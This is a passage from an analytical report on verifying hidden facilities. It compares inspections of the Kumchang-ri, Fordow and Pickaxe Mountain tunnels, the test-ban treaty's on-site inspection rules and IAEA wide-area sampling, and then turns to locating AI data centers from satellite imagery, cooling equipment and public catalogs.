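The department concluded that the site contained neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. It judged the size and layout of the tunnels unsuitable for a reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like that at Yongbyon, and poorly designed for reprocessing. It added that such a large underground space could support a nuclear facility after substantial modifications. The published conclusions give no dimensions, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

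The reported volume helps explain how the analysts could have been misled. A spoil heap shows roughly how much rock came out of a mountain but not the shape of the hole. If the South Korean figure of 400,000 cubic meters was right, the rock could have come from a single hall 74 meters long, wide and high, or from 4 kilometers of tunnel 10 meters wide and high. A graphite reactor is a massive stack of blocks that needs one tall hall, but the team found a network of tunnels.

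A gravity survey could in principle have distinguished the two shapes. In rock with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimeter, as in the earlier tunnel example, a cavity of that volume is a gap of 800 million kilograms. Directly above a single hall whose center is 100 meters down, gravity would be weaker by about

G × (8 × 10⁸ kg) / (100 m)² ≈ 530 microgals.

If the same volume were spread along 4 kilometers of tunnel at that depth, the signal above a tunnel would be about 27 microgals. A crew on the mountainside with a gravimeter accurate to a few microgals could probably distinguish the hall from the tunnels, though correcting for steep slopes would add error. From an aircraft a kilometer away, the hall's signal would be about 5 microgals, roughly a two-hundredth of the smallest signal that moving gravimeters could resolve at the time. The survey would therefore have required North Korea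 to allow a crew onto the mountain, and at that point the Americans could have asked to go inside instead.

At the May briefing, a reporter asked whether the North Koreans had used the months of stalling to fool the inspectors. State Department spokesman James Rubin replied that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive, so there had been no large installation to dismantle. He added that the United States had other ways of monitoring the site. His argument is strong when applied to a reactor, because bare rock walls are hard to fake and a cavern's shape is even harder to change. But it doesn't rule out a plan to enlarge the tunnels later, and the State Department acknowledged in its June 23 *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) that "suspicions remain."

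The Americans had negotiated for repeat visits because they expected an inconclusive result. Rubin said that access provided information and also served as a deterrent, since the North would know that the inspectors were coming back. The State Department's *Second U.S. Visit to Kumchang-ni to Start May 23* (2000) announced a return to confirm the first team's work. The second team left on May 27 and reported that nothing had changed (State Department, 2000).

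Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. NTI relays a defector's claim that they vented exhaust from a secret uranium mill about 30 kilometers away. The claim reached South Korea through a translation of a Chinese debriefing. The engineering is also implausible, because a duct 30 kilometers long with a cross-section of 10 square meters would require excavating 300,000 cubic meters, three-quarters of the whole complex's reported volume.

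Gary Samore, the White House official who had urged Berger to take the DIA's reading seriously, told Chinoy that doing so was probably the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant. Meanwhile, North Korea was pursuing a different program that required no giant cavern. By 1999, according to an account that Froscher cites, the US Department of Energy was reporting that the North had reached the first stage of a uranium enrichment program with Pakistan's help. The evidence was the North's attempts to buy equipment. In November 2002, the CIA told Congress that the North was building an enrichment plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year.

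### A second mystery one kilometer away

In February 2026, Albright and Faragasso reported in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* that several officials from North Asia had told their institute of a site at Kumchang-ri where North Korea tested high explosives for nuclear weapons. The officials did not reveal its location, so the researchers searched Google Earth images of the area around the Kumchang-ri tunnels and found a candidate a kilometer away.

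The site has a bunker with earth banks on three sides, next to a cleared pad with what look like blast craters 5 to 7.8 meters wide. It appears in images from as early as 2010. Another group, Strategic Sentinel, had already identified it as a missile launch site. Albright and Faragasso's interpretation is more convincing if the marks are craters from repeated blasts, but they were also looking for a particular kind of site, as the DIA's analysts were in 1998.

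Even a visit may not settle a question like this. According to Albright and Faragasso, North Korea let the IAEA see an earlier explosives site beside Yongbyon in September 1992 but refused to let it take environmental samples. North Korea said that workers there used explosives to shape metal, and the agency could not prove otherwise. Explosives testing for a weapon and for metalworking can look much the same to inspectors at the site. At Kumchang-ri in 1999, by contrast, a team could determine whether the tunnels could hold a reactor by measuring them.

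### Fordow from first digging to first inspection

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built under a mountain about 20 kilometers north of Qom. The fullest account of its discovery is the IAEA's November 16, 2009 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Satellite images show construction at the site |
| 2006 | Construction resumes; several governments later allege that design of the plant began this year |
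| Second half of 2007 | By Iran's account, its atomic energy organization receives the site and starts building the plant |
| September 21, 2009 | Iran writes to the IAEA that it is building a second enrichment plant |
| September 25 | The United States, Britain and France reveal the site publicly; the IAEA asks for access |
| October 4 | Iran agrees to a visit |
| October 26–27 | Inspectors examine the plant |

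Western diplomats quoted in Heinrich's *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity* (2009) said Iran sent its letter after learning that American, French and British intelligence services had found the plant. The letter did not say where the plant was. Four days later, the three governments called for an immediate inspection, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

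The intelligence services evidently knew what was inside the plant. Several IAEA member states had given the agency extensive information about its design, and inspectors found that this information matched the building. Satellites can't photograph the inside of a mountain, so the information probably came from documents, intercepted messages or someone with access. It isn't clear from the IAEA report how or when the services first noticed the site.

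The IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed construction at Fordo from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Anyone could have bought these images, but Iran covers more than 1.6 million square kilometers, and a new entrance in a hillside is easy to miss or to mistake for an ordinary military bunker. Once the site was public, outside analysts used satellite imagery to look for its coordinates. FAS's *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, written before the inspection results were out, predicted that images published by Jane's, a defense publisher, would remain their best source.

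Inspectors established what the Fordow plant contained by examining every area, photographing the pipework, taking environmental samples and assessing the capacity of the equipment. Iran was preparing the halls for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in 16 linked groups called cascades. The mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets were in place, but there were no centrifuges yet. Environmental samples can reveal past work with uranium even after the material has gone. Samples from Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz, for example, had contained particles enriched to as much as 4.4 percent. Inspectors would use the Fordow samples to check Iran's statement that it had not yet brought any nuclear material there.

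Neither the list of methods nor the State Department's list for Kumchang-ri includes a gravity, seismic, radar or electrical survey. Iran gave the inspectors access to all areas, and they had the plant's design from two independent sources, so a survey of the mountain from outside would have added little. Such a survey might have helped to check for a hidden hall next to the declared ones, but the IAEA report mentions no such check.

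### What the inspectors could not see

After the inspection, nobody disputed that Fordow was an enrichment plant, but the IAEA still had questions about why Iran had built it. Iran said that its main plant, Natanz, was under threat of military attack and that it wanted a smaller plant that could keep enriching if Natanz was destroyed. Iran was suspected of having meant to keep Fordow secret and of declaring it only because others had found it.

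Much of the dispute was about when Iran decided to build the plant. In 2003, Iran had accepted a rule that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, but it stopped applying the rule in March 2007. Other governments said the design work began in 2006, and if Iran had made the decision by then, it broke a rule it still accepted. Iran said it made the decision in the second half of 2007, so it could argue that the rule no longer bound it. The IAEA rejected that argument and considered Iran in breach even on Iran's own dates.

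Satellite images couldn't show when Iran decided to use Fordow for enrichment. Iran said it had already prepared the site as one of several protected locations for various organizations, and only later turned it into an enrichment plant. A 2004 image showing a tunnel entrance is consistent with both this account and a plan to enrich uranium there from the start. To check Iran's account, the IAEA asked to interview the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings.

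The IAEA told Iran that its late declaration of Fordow had reduced the agency's confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants. Iran replied that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. The agency then asked whether Iran had decided to build any, which the reply had not covered. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iran's envoy responded to the resolution that followed by saying Iran would end its voluntary cooperation.

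### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is a ridge just south of Iran's Natanz enrichment complex. Iran began digging there after an explosion in July 2020 wrecked a building at Natanz where it assembled centrifuges. It said it would put the replacement inside the nearby mountains. By 2023, commercial satellite images showed four entrances, two on the east side and two on the west. Analysts at the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation institute in California, used the size of the spoil heaps and other satellite data to estimate that the halls were 80 to 100 meters deep.

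Iran's explanation is plausible, because a country that has lost a workshop to sabotage has good reason to build the next one underground. But a space big enough to assemble centrifuges might also be big enough to run them, and either kind of equipment could go in through the same doors. In April 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had asked Iran what the tunnels were for and Iran had replied that it was none of the agency's business.

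American bombers struck Fordow and Natanz in June 2025 but not Pickaxe Mountain. Images from the following months showed a wall around most of the site, larger spoil heaps and reinforcement at one of the entrances. These changes suggest that Iran valued the site more after the strikes, but they don't show whether Iran planned to make centrifuges, enrich uranium or store material there. IAEA inspectors had not been inside by the end of 2025, five years after digging began.

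### How long confirmation took

| | Kumchang-ri | Fordow | Pickaxe Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging visible from | 1989 | 2002–2004 | 2020 |
| Public suspicion or disclosure | August 1998 | September 2009 | By 2023 |
| First inspection | May 1999 | October 2009 | None by the end of 2025 |
| From first digging to inspection | About 10 years | 5 to 7 years | More than 5 years so far |
| From public disclosure to inspection | 9 months | 31 days | More than 2 years so far |
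| What inspectors found | Empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor | An unfinished enrichment plant | – |
| Still unknown | What the tunnels were for | When and why Iran decided to build it | What the halls are for |

The on-site work took two days at Fordow and three at Kumchang-ri. Almost all the delay came from two other stages: recognizing that an excavation might be important, and getting permission to enter. Better satellites could shorten the first stage, but the second depends on the host country. Iran opened Fordow within a month, when three governments had already described the plant in public and refusal would have looked like an admission. North Korea's cavern was empty, so it could demand something in return for access without revealing a nuclear facility.

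A state with more to hide may refuse outright, as North Korea did after the IAEA's first inspections at Yongbyon in 1992. American satellite images showed what appeared to be camouflaged nuclear waste sites near the reprocessing plant. The agency suspected that the North had separated more plutonium than the roughly 100 grams it had declared, and samples from the waste would have helped establish the true amount. The inspectors already knew which places they wanted to see, so they didn't need to search. The IAEA formally requested special inspections, but in March 1993 North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but the 1994 agreement postponed the question of the missing plutonium until work on the North's new reactors was well under way, and the agreement collapsed before that happened.

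## How the test-ban treaty and nuclear safeguards limit the area to be searched

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It sets in advance who decides on an inspection, how large an area the inspectors may search and how many days they have, so governments need not bargain over access as they did at Kumchang-ri. The IAEA uses nuclear safeguards to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The safeguards include a clause for sampling a whole country, but the agency has never used it.

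### From a seismic signal to a map

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a global network of stations that can detect an underground explosion on another continent. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the network is about 90 percent complete and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when finished. The treaty text (CTBTO, 2023) lists 170 seismic stations, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty of those 80 must also measure noble gases, such as the xenon that a nuclear explosion produces.

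Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reached different stations. The waves travel at about 8 kilometers per second below the Earth's crust, so an unexplained one-second delay corresponds to about 8 kilometers on the ground. The organization's data center then produces a screened list, which leaves out events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other harmless causes, but it leaves the final judgment to governments.

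Any member state can ask for an inspection, but it must base the request on data from the global network, technical information from its own satellites and sensors, or both. The request must give the estimated position, depth and time of the event, with margins of error, and show the proposed boundary of the search area on a map. A defector's account like the one that led South Korea to the third tunnel would not be enough on its own.

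The inspection area must be continuous, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometers and measure no more than 50 kilometers in any direction. That is a thousandth of the country in the earlier estimate of a national survey. A circle of that size has a radius r of 17.8 kilometers. If the location errors north–south and east–west follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the true site lies inside the circle is

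p = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²).

The test-ban treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometers. Suppose that area is a circle centered on the seismic estimate of the event's location, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ in each horizontal direction. The chance that the circle contains the true location is then 96 percent if σ is 7 kilometers, 80 percent if it is 10 and 51 percent if it is 15. The cap therefore works well only if σ is about 10 kilometers or less. With a poorer estimate, the inspectors could do everything right and still search the wrong area.

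### Votes and deadlines

The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, decides whether an inspection goes ahead.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Suspected state explains the event | 72 hours after the organization asks |
| Council votes on the request | 96 hours after receiving it |
| Team reaches the country | 6 days after the council receives the request |
| Team starts work in the area | 72 hours after arrival |
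| Team sends a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| Inspection ends | 60 days after approval |
| Optional extension | Up to 70 more days |

Approving an inspection takes 30 council votes, so 22 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. Once the inspection team has sent its progress report, the work continues unless at least 26 members, a majority of the council, vote within 72 hours to stop it. A government with many allies on the council would therefore have a better chance of blocking the request than of stopping the inspection after that report.

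Under this schedule, inspectors would arrive much sooner than they did at Fordow or Kumchang-ri. The council can discourage frivolous requests by charging the requesting state for the preparations or suspending its right to request inspections.

Inspectors need to reach a suspected test site quickly because the radioactive evidence decays. CTBTO's *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2023) describes the window for sending a team as narrow. Xenon-133, one of the gases that can seep up from a nuclear explosion, has a half-life of about five days, so about 0.04 percent of it remains after 60 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days, so about 30 percent remains after 60 days.

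### How the inspectors shrink the area

The treaty allows up to 40 inspectors in the country at a time, not counting the extra people needed for drilling. Until the council lets the inspection continue, they may use only methods that cover ground quickly or respond to traces of an explosion. They can look for disturbed ground, measure radioactivity, and sample soil, water and gas. They can also set out seismometers to record aftershocks, the small tremors that follow as broken rock settles. A finished bunker does not produce aftershocks, and the treaty lists "to localize the search area" as one reason for recording them. If the council and the team both use all their allotted time, the team has about 20 days for this work before the progress report is due.

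The team is also entitled to 12 hours of flying over the area, with binoculars and cameras. At the 216 kilometers an hour assumed for the national survey, an aircraft could fly about 2,600 kilometers in that time, enough to cover the area in parallel lines a little under 400 meters apart. That is close enough to spot a fresh road or a patch of collapsed ground. The aircraft may carry infrared cameras, gamma-ray detectors and magnetometers only on additional flights, which need the host's consent.

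After the council lets the inspection continue, the team may use active seismic surveys, gravity and magnetic mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical measurements. At the pace of the Florida cave survey, gravity readings every 50 meters take 120 hours of labor per square kilometer. If all 40 inspectors did only this work for ten hours a day over the remaining 35 days, they could cover about 117 square kilometers. A more realistic crew of five would cover about 15. The earlier methods therefore have to eliminate most of the area, and all but 1.5 percent of it if the gravity crew has only five people. The full 70-day extension would triple the time available.

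Drilling for radioactive samples from the suspected explosion point comes last and needs a separate majority vote. It can settle the question because a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris in the rock, which distinguishes the site from a natural cave. Bunkers and tunnels leave no such debris, so a borehole drilled to find one may hit a natural cavity instead, as the six Korean boreholes did.

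The host may keep parts of the area off limits to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It can declare up to 50 square kilometers of restricted sites, each no larger than 4 square kilometers. Inspectors may place instruments along the boundary and look in, and they can negotiate limited access if they show that they can't do the work from outside. The center of a square site of 4 square kilometers is a kilometer from the nearest edge, too far for most of the instruments in the JASON scorecard to detect anything there from outside, although gas and aftershocks can travel farther. Restricted sites can cover 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area, and a state planning a secret test would presumably try to put it in one of them.

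No inspector has ever carried out this sequence in a real inspection, because inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect, although its monitoring stations already work. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that 188 countries have signed the treaty, but it takes effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. According to Chernenko's interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the United States has not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

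### Exercises in Jordan and Namibia

The organization has instead rehearsed inspections in full-scale exercises, beginning in Kazakhstan in 2008. The second took place beside the Dead Sea in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014, with a fictional state called Maridia as the suspect. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* puts the cost at $10.3 million, including contributions in kind, and reports that an inspection team of 40 searched about 1,000 square kilometers of rugged ground. More than 200 experts took part, some playing officials of the inspected state. The inspection itself lasted 30 days, compared with the 130 the treaty could allow, according to Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion*.

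CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* reports that the team used 15 of the 17 available techniques and that Lassina Zerbo, then the organization's head, said the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. An exercise like this cannot establish nearly that much. Zerbo described how well the parts of the system worked but did not say whether the inspectors had found the staged explosion site. The mountains limited aftershock monitoring in ways the organizers had not expected from practice runs in Austria and Hungary.

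The third exercise runs from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region of Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts are taking part, with 150 tonnes of equipment and a base in Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the teams are searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites, at a cost of 150 million Namibian dollars. They were still in the field in early November, so there is no result yet.

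Exercises like these test whether 40 people can divide up a large area, keep their equipment running and agree on what they have found, but they test detection less well. Floyd told Chernenko that the organizers in Namibia had placed physical evidence on the ground but no nuclear material. Without an explosion there is no fresh cavity, no gas rising from one and no real aftershock, so the organizers must simulate the signs that would guide a real inspection. A conference poster, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls this artificiality unavoidable and adds that organizers have the advantage of choosing the location.

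The organizers also put the staged site inside the inspection area, so p, the chance that the searched area contains the target, is 100 percent in the formula for the share of true alarms. In a real inspection, p would depend on the seismic estimate and on how well the requesting state had drawn the boundary. The exercises leave that part of the problem to the global network.

### Three inspections or seven

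In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships to police a test ban. They knew the stations would sometimes record an event that could be either an earthquake or an explosion, and that someone would have to visit the site to find out. The Soviet Union wanted a say over each visit. In 1959, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections a year that neither side could veto.

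The two sides then argued about the number of inspections. In 1960, the United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow later withdrew its offer, then renewed it in December 1962. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, stood at three. Neither number came from a seismologist, and according to Daley, each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley adds that inspections also offered opportunities for espionage.

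A simple calculation shows how much seismology could contribute. Suppose the seismic network records 70 unexplained events in the Soviet Union in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognize a test when they visit one.

| Secret tests among the 70 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 38% | 68% |

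Seven inspections are better than three, but neither number would reliably catch a single test. Whether a 38 percent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government from a series of ten tests depends on how much it wanted the tests and how much it feared being caught, neither of which a seismologist can measure. For the Soviet government, accepting seven inspections instead of three meant four more visits a year by foreigners who might see something unrelated to testing.

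Better seismometers could have reduced the number of inspections needed. If the network had left only 30 events unexplained, three inspections would have had the same 10 percent chance of catching a single test as seven would among 70. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, which would have improved the odds with either side's number of inspections.

The technical evidence was disputed. A state could weaken the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Daley describes how opponents of a ban made the most generous assumptions about how well decoupling would work and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. He concludes that neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

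The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. The 1996 treaty has no annual quota of inspections, although a state never has to accept two at once. A council vote on each event has replaced the political judgment about how many inspections are enough. The quota idea has since reappeared in proposals for inspecting AI data centers.

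### The safeguards clause for a whole country

A secret enrichment plant produces no explosion to detect, so the IAEA needed a different approach. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large undeclared enrichment program, partly at a site the agency was already visiting. In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can accept in addition to ordinary safeguards. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples there. Like those samples, the swipes that inspectors took at Fordow test a place the agency already knows about.

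Article 9 of the protocol goes further by providing for wide-area environmental sampling. The agency would collect air, water, soil or vegetation from a set of locations it chooses, to help it judge whether there is undeclared nuclear work anywhere in a wide area. Of all the arrangements so far, this comes closest to a legal right to search a country. But the agency can't ask for access under Article 9 until its board has approved the method and procedures and the agency has then consulted the state concerned. The board had still not approved them a quarter of a century after the protocol was agreed.

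The method depends on what a plant releases. Reprocessing is easier to detect, because cutting up and dissolving spent fuel frees krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap and travels far on the wind. But commercial reprocessing has already spread krypton-85 around the world, so a monitoring station has to pick out a small rise above a background that changes with the wind. Centrifuges are harder to detect because they run below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking pipe tends to draw air in rather than let uranium out. The little uranium that does escape forms particles, many of which settle nearby.

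The number of stations depends on how far the traces travel. The following estimate assumes a country of 1.6 million square kilometers (roughly the size of Iran), one sample per station per week, a cost of $1,000 per analysis, and one false alarm per thousand samples.

| Distance between stations | Stations | Samples per year | Cost of analysis | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 40 | 2,080 | $2 million | 2 |
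| 50 km | 640 | 33,280 | $33 million | 33 |
| 10 km | 16,000 | 832,000 | $832 million | 832 |

The widest spacing would be affordable, but it would work only for gas, and only if the plant releases a lot of it. The closest spacing might pick up particles from a carelessly run enrichment plant, but it would cost more than the IAEA's entire regular budget, which is somewhat over €400 million a year. Building the stations and sending people to empty them would cost extra. The assumed prices and error rates could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the number of stations follows from simple geometry.

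A true alarm would also leave a large area to search. In a steady wind of 5 meters per second, air travels about 430 kilometers a day. A filter that has collected dust for a week can't show on which day the particles arrived, so they might have come from anywhere within 3,000 kilometers upwind. Daily samples would narrow the area but would cost seven times as much to analyze.

The board has good reasons to hesitate over cost and false alarms, and there are political reasons too. A government with nothing to hide may still dislike foreign instruments sampling its air for traces of all its industrial and military activity. The clause also binds only states that accept the protocol. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped, and North Korea has never accepted it.

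### The difference an explosion makes

The global network can cover the planet with 80 radionuclide stations, or one for every 6.4 million square kilometers, because it doesn't have to find a test from radioactivity alone. The seismic signal gives a time and an approximate position, so analysts can check whether the wind could have carried a trace of xenon from that place, starting at that time. They can't do the same check for a steady leak from a hidden plant, because it has no starting time.

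| | Test-ban inspection | Wide-area sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the search | A seismic signal or other technical data | Nothing in particular |
| Area at the start | At most 1,000 km² | Up to the whole country |
| Time limit | 60 days, or 130 with an extension | None fixed |
| Who must approve | 30 of 51 council members, for each inspection | IAEA board, once for the method, followed by consultation with the state |
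| Status | Treaty not in force | Method not approved |

A country can quiet a centrifuge hall with better mountings and a deeper site, but it has to dig an enormous cavity to muffle a nuclear test.

Even after an explosion, seismic data only indicate where inspectors should look. Floyd said in the CTBTO's (2025) announcement of the Namibian exercise that final confirmation must come from what inspectors find on the ground. If a plant produces no detectable seismic signal, inspectors need another source to know where to start, such as a satellite image, a record of imported equipment or the kind of intelligence that exposed Fordow.

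## Finding AI data centers from imagery, electricity use, chip records and informants

An AI data center is one or more buildings filled with chips that train and run AI models. Distant seismic stations cannot detect one, so searchers have no recorded event to start from. But a large data center uses a lot of electricity day and night, nearly all of which leaves as heat. It also needs chips that only a few companies can make, and people to install and repair them.

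Analysts measure the size of AI data centers in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026 by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, estimates the smallest data center that each detection method can find. According to the paper, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

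### Why cooling equipment gives a data center away

A 10-megawatt site fits in about 2,000 square meters, so it produces 5,000 watts of heat per square meter of floor, about five times what the midday sun delivers to the ground. Ordinary air conditioning can't remove that much, so the operator installs rows of chillers, which refrigerate the cooling water, or cooling towers, which blow air over warm water to remove heat by evaporation. Both need large fans, usually beside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph them.

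About 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. A search of the whole country would still find many small buildings with towers, because the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings and 3 percent of them is more than 150,000. An analyst would have to distinguish the tall ground-level towers of a 10-megawatt site from the small rooftop units that some of these buildings have.

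Below that size, cooling equipment quickly becomes harder to distinguish from that of ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that sit on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

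### Epoch AI's catalog

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that infer how much electrical power the computers inside use.

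At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Elsewhere, the model's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. The researchers tuned the model on those same reference values, so it may do worse at a new site. It also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

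The search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, the researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They then looked through satellite images of Madison County, which they could do without anyone's permission, and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The article had narrowed the search from a whole country to a county of a little under 2,000 square kilometers, about twice the largest area that test-ban inspectors may search.

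The researchers sometimes find a site nobody had pointed them to. While looking for part of a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. But they were looking in that area because they already knew companies built data centers there.

The catalog has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites on August 4, 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44 percent of capacity for September 16. By December 3, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the catalog could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to 70 percent of that capacity.

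Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's catalog is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant total. Epoch AI estimates that its 96 cataloged sites have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. If the rest of the world's AI chips use power at the same rate, the uncataloged 54 percent would draw about 18 gigawatts, enough for 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts each. A treaty inspector would have to sort through these ordinary sites to find an undeclared one.

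The catalog also doesn't show how many sites the researchers would have found from imagery alone. The companies that own the sites announce their plans, apply for permits and invite the press, and a government hiding a data center would do none of that. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see at legitimate sites. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

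### Two sites seen from above

Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show what images add once analysts know where to look. The first covers a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts.

A satellite image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Nobody had yet announced a data center there, and nothing in the image points to one. By October 14, the day before the announcement, a free 10-meter-resolution image showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground.

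Later images contradicted the company. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The images provided an independent check on Khazna's claims only because Khazna had said where it was building.

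The second case is Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Images from October 2025 showed three substations. The local utility had reported that one could supply 8 megawatts and another would supply 150. The third was about as big as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it could supply about the same amount. This fits the utility's statement that xAI had asked for 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts.

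Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, although the company had permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The airplane had flown over Memphis specifically to photograph the site, and a state hiding a data center could refuse such flights access to its airspace.

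The report is skeptical about using images to find unknown data centers. Even very large sites may have buildings too generic to identify unless analysts already know the location, and smaller data centers may occupy part of an existing building. Images work best during construction, when large areas of ground change from month to month. Once a site is running, little changes except the vehicles in the parking lot.

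Buying images of a whole country is affordable. Commercial high-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering the 1,000,000-square-kilometer country in the earlier estimate would cost at least $15 million, about an eighth of the cost of the airborne survey. Satellite imaging also doesn't require the host's consent. Deciding which buildings in the images deserve a closer look is harder than buying them.

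### An automatic search for data centers

Software can do some of that sorting. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in his sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

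The result is encouraging but hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 megawatts the sample included. If there were 30, finding all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 10 percent. The four missed sites are also too few to show where the method stops working. A program that found half of all small data centers would miss four out of four about 6 percent of the time. None of the sites had a capacity between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range.

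Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for the smallest reliably detectable site comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. They don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, and the earlier calculation showed that a national search depends heavily on that rate.

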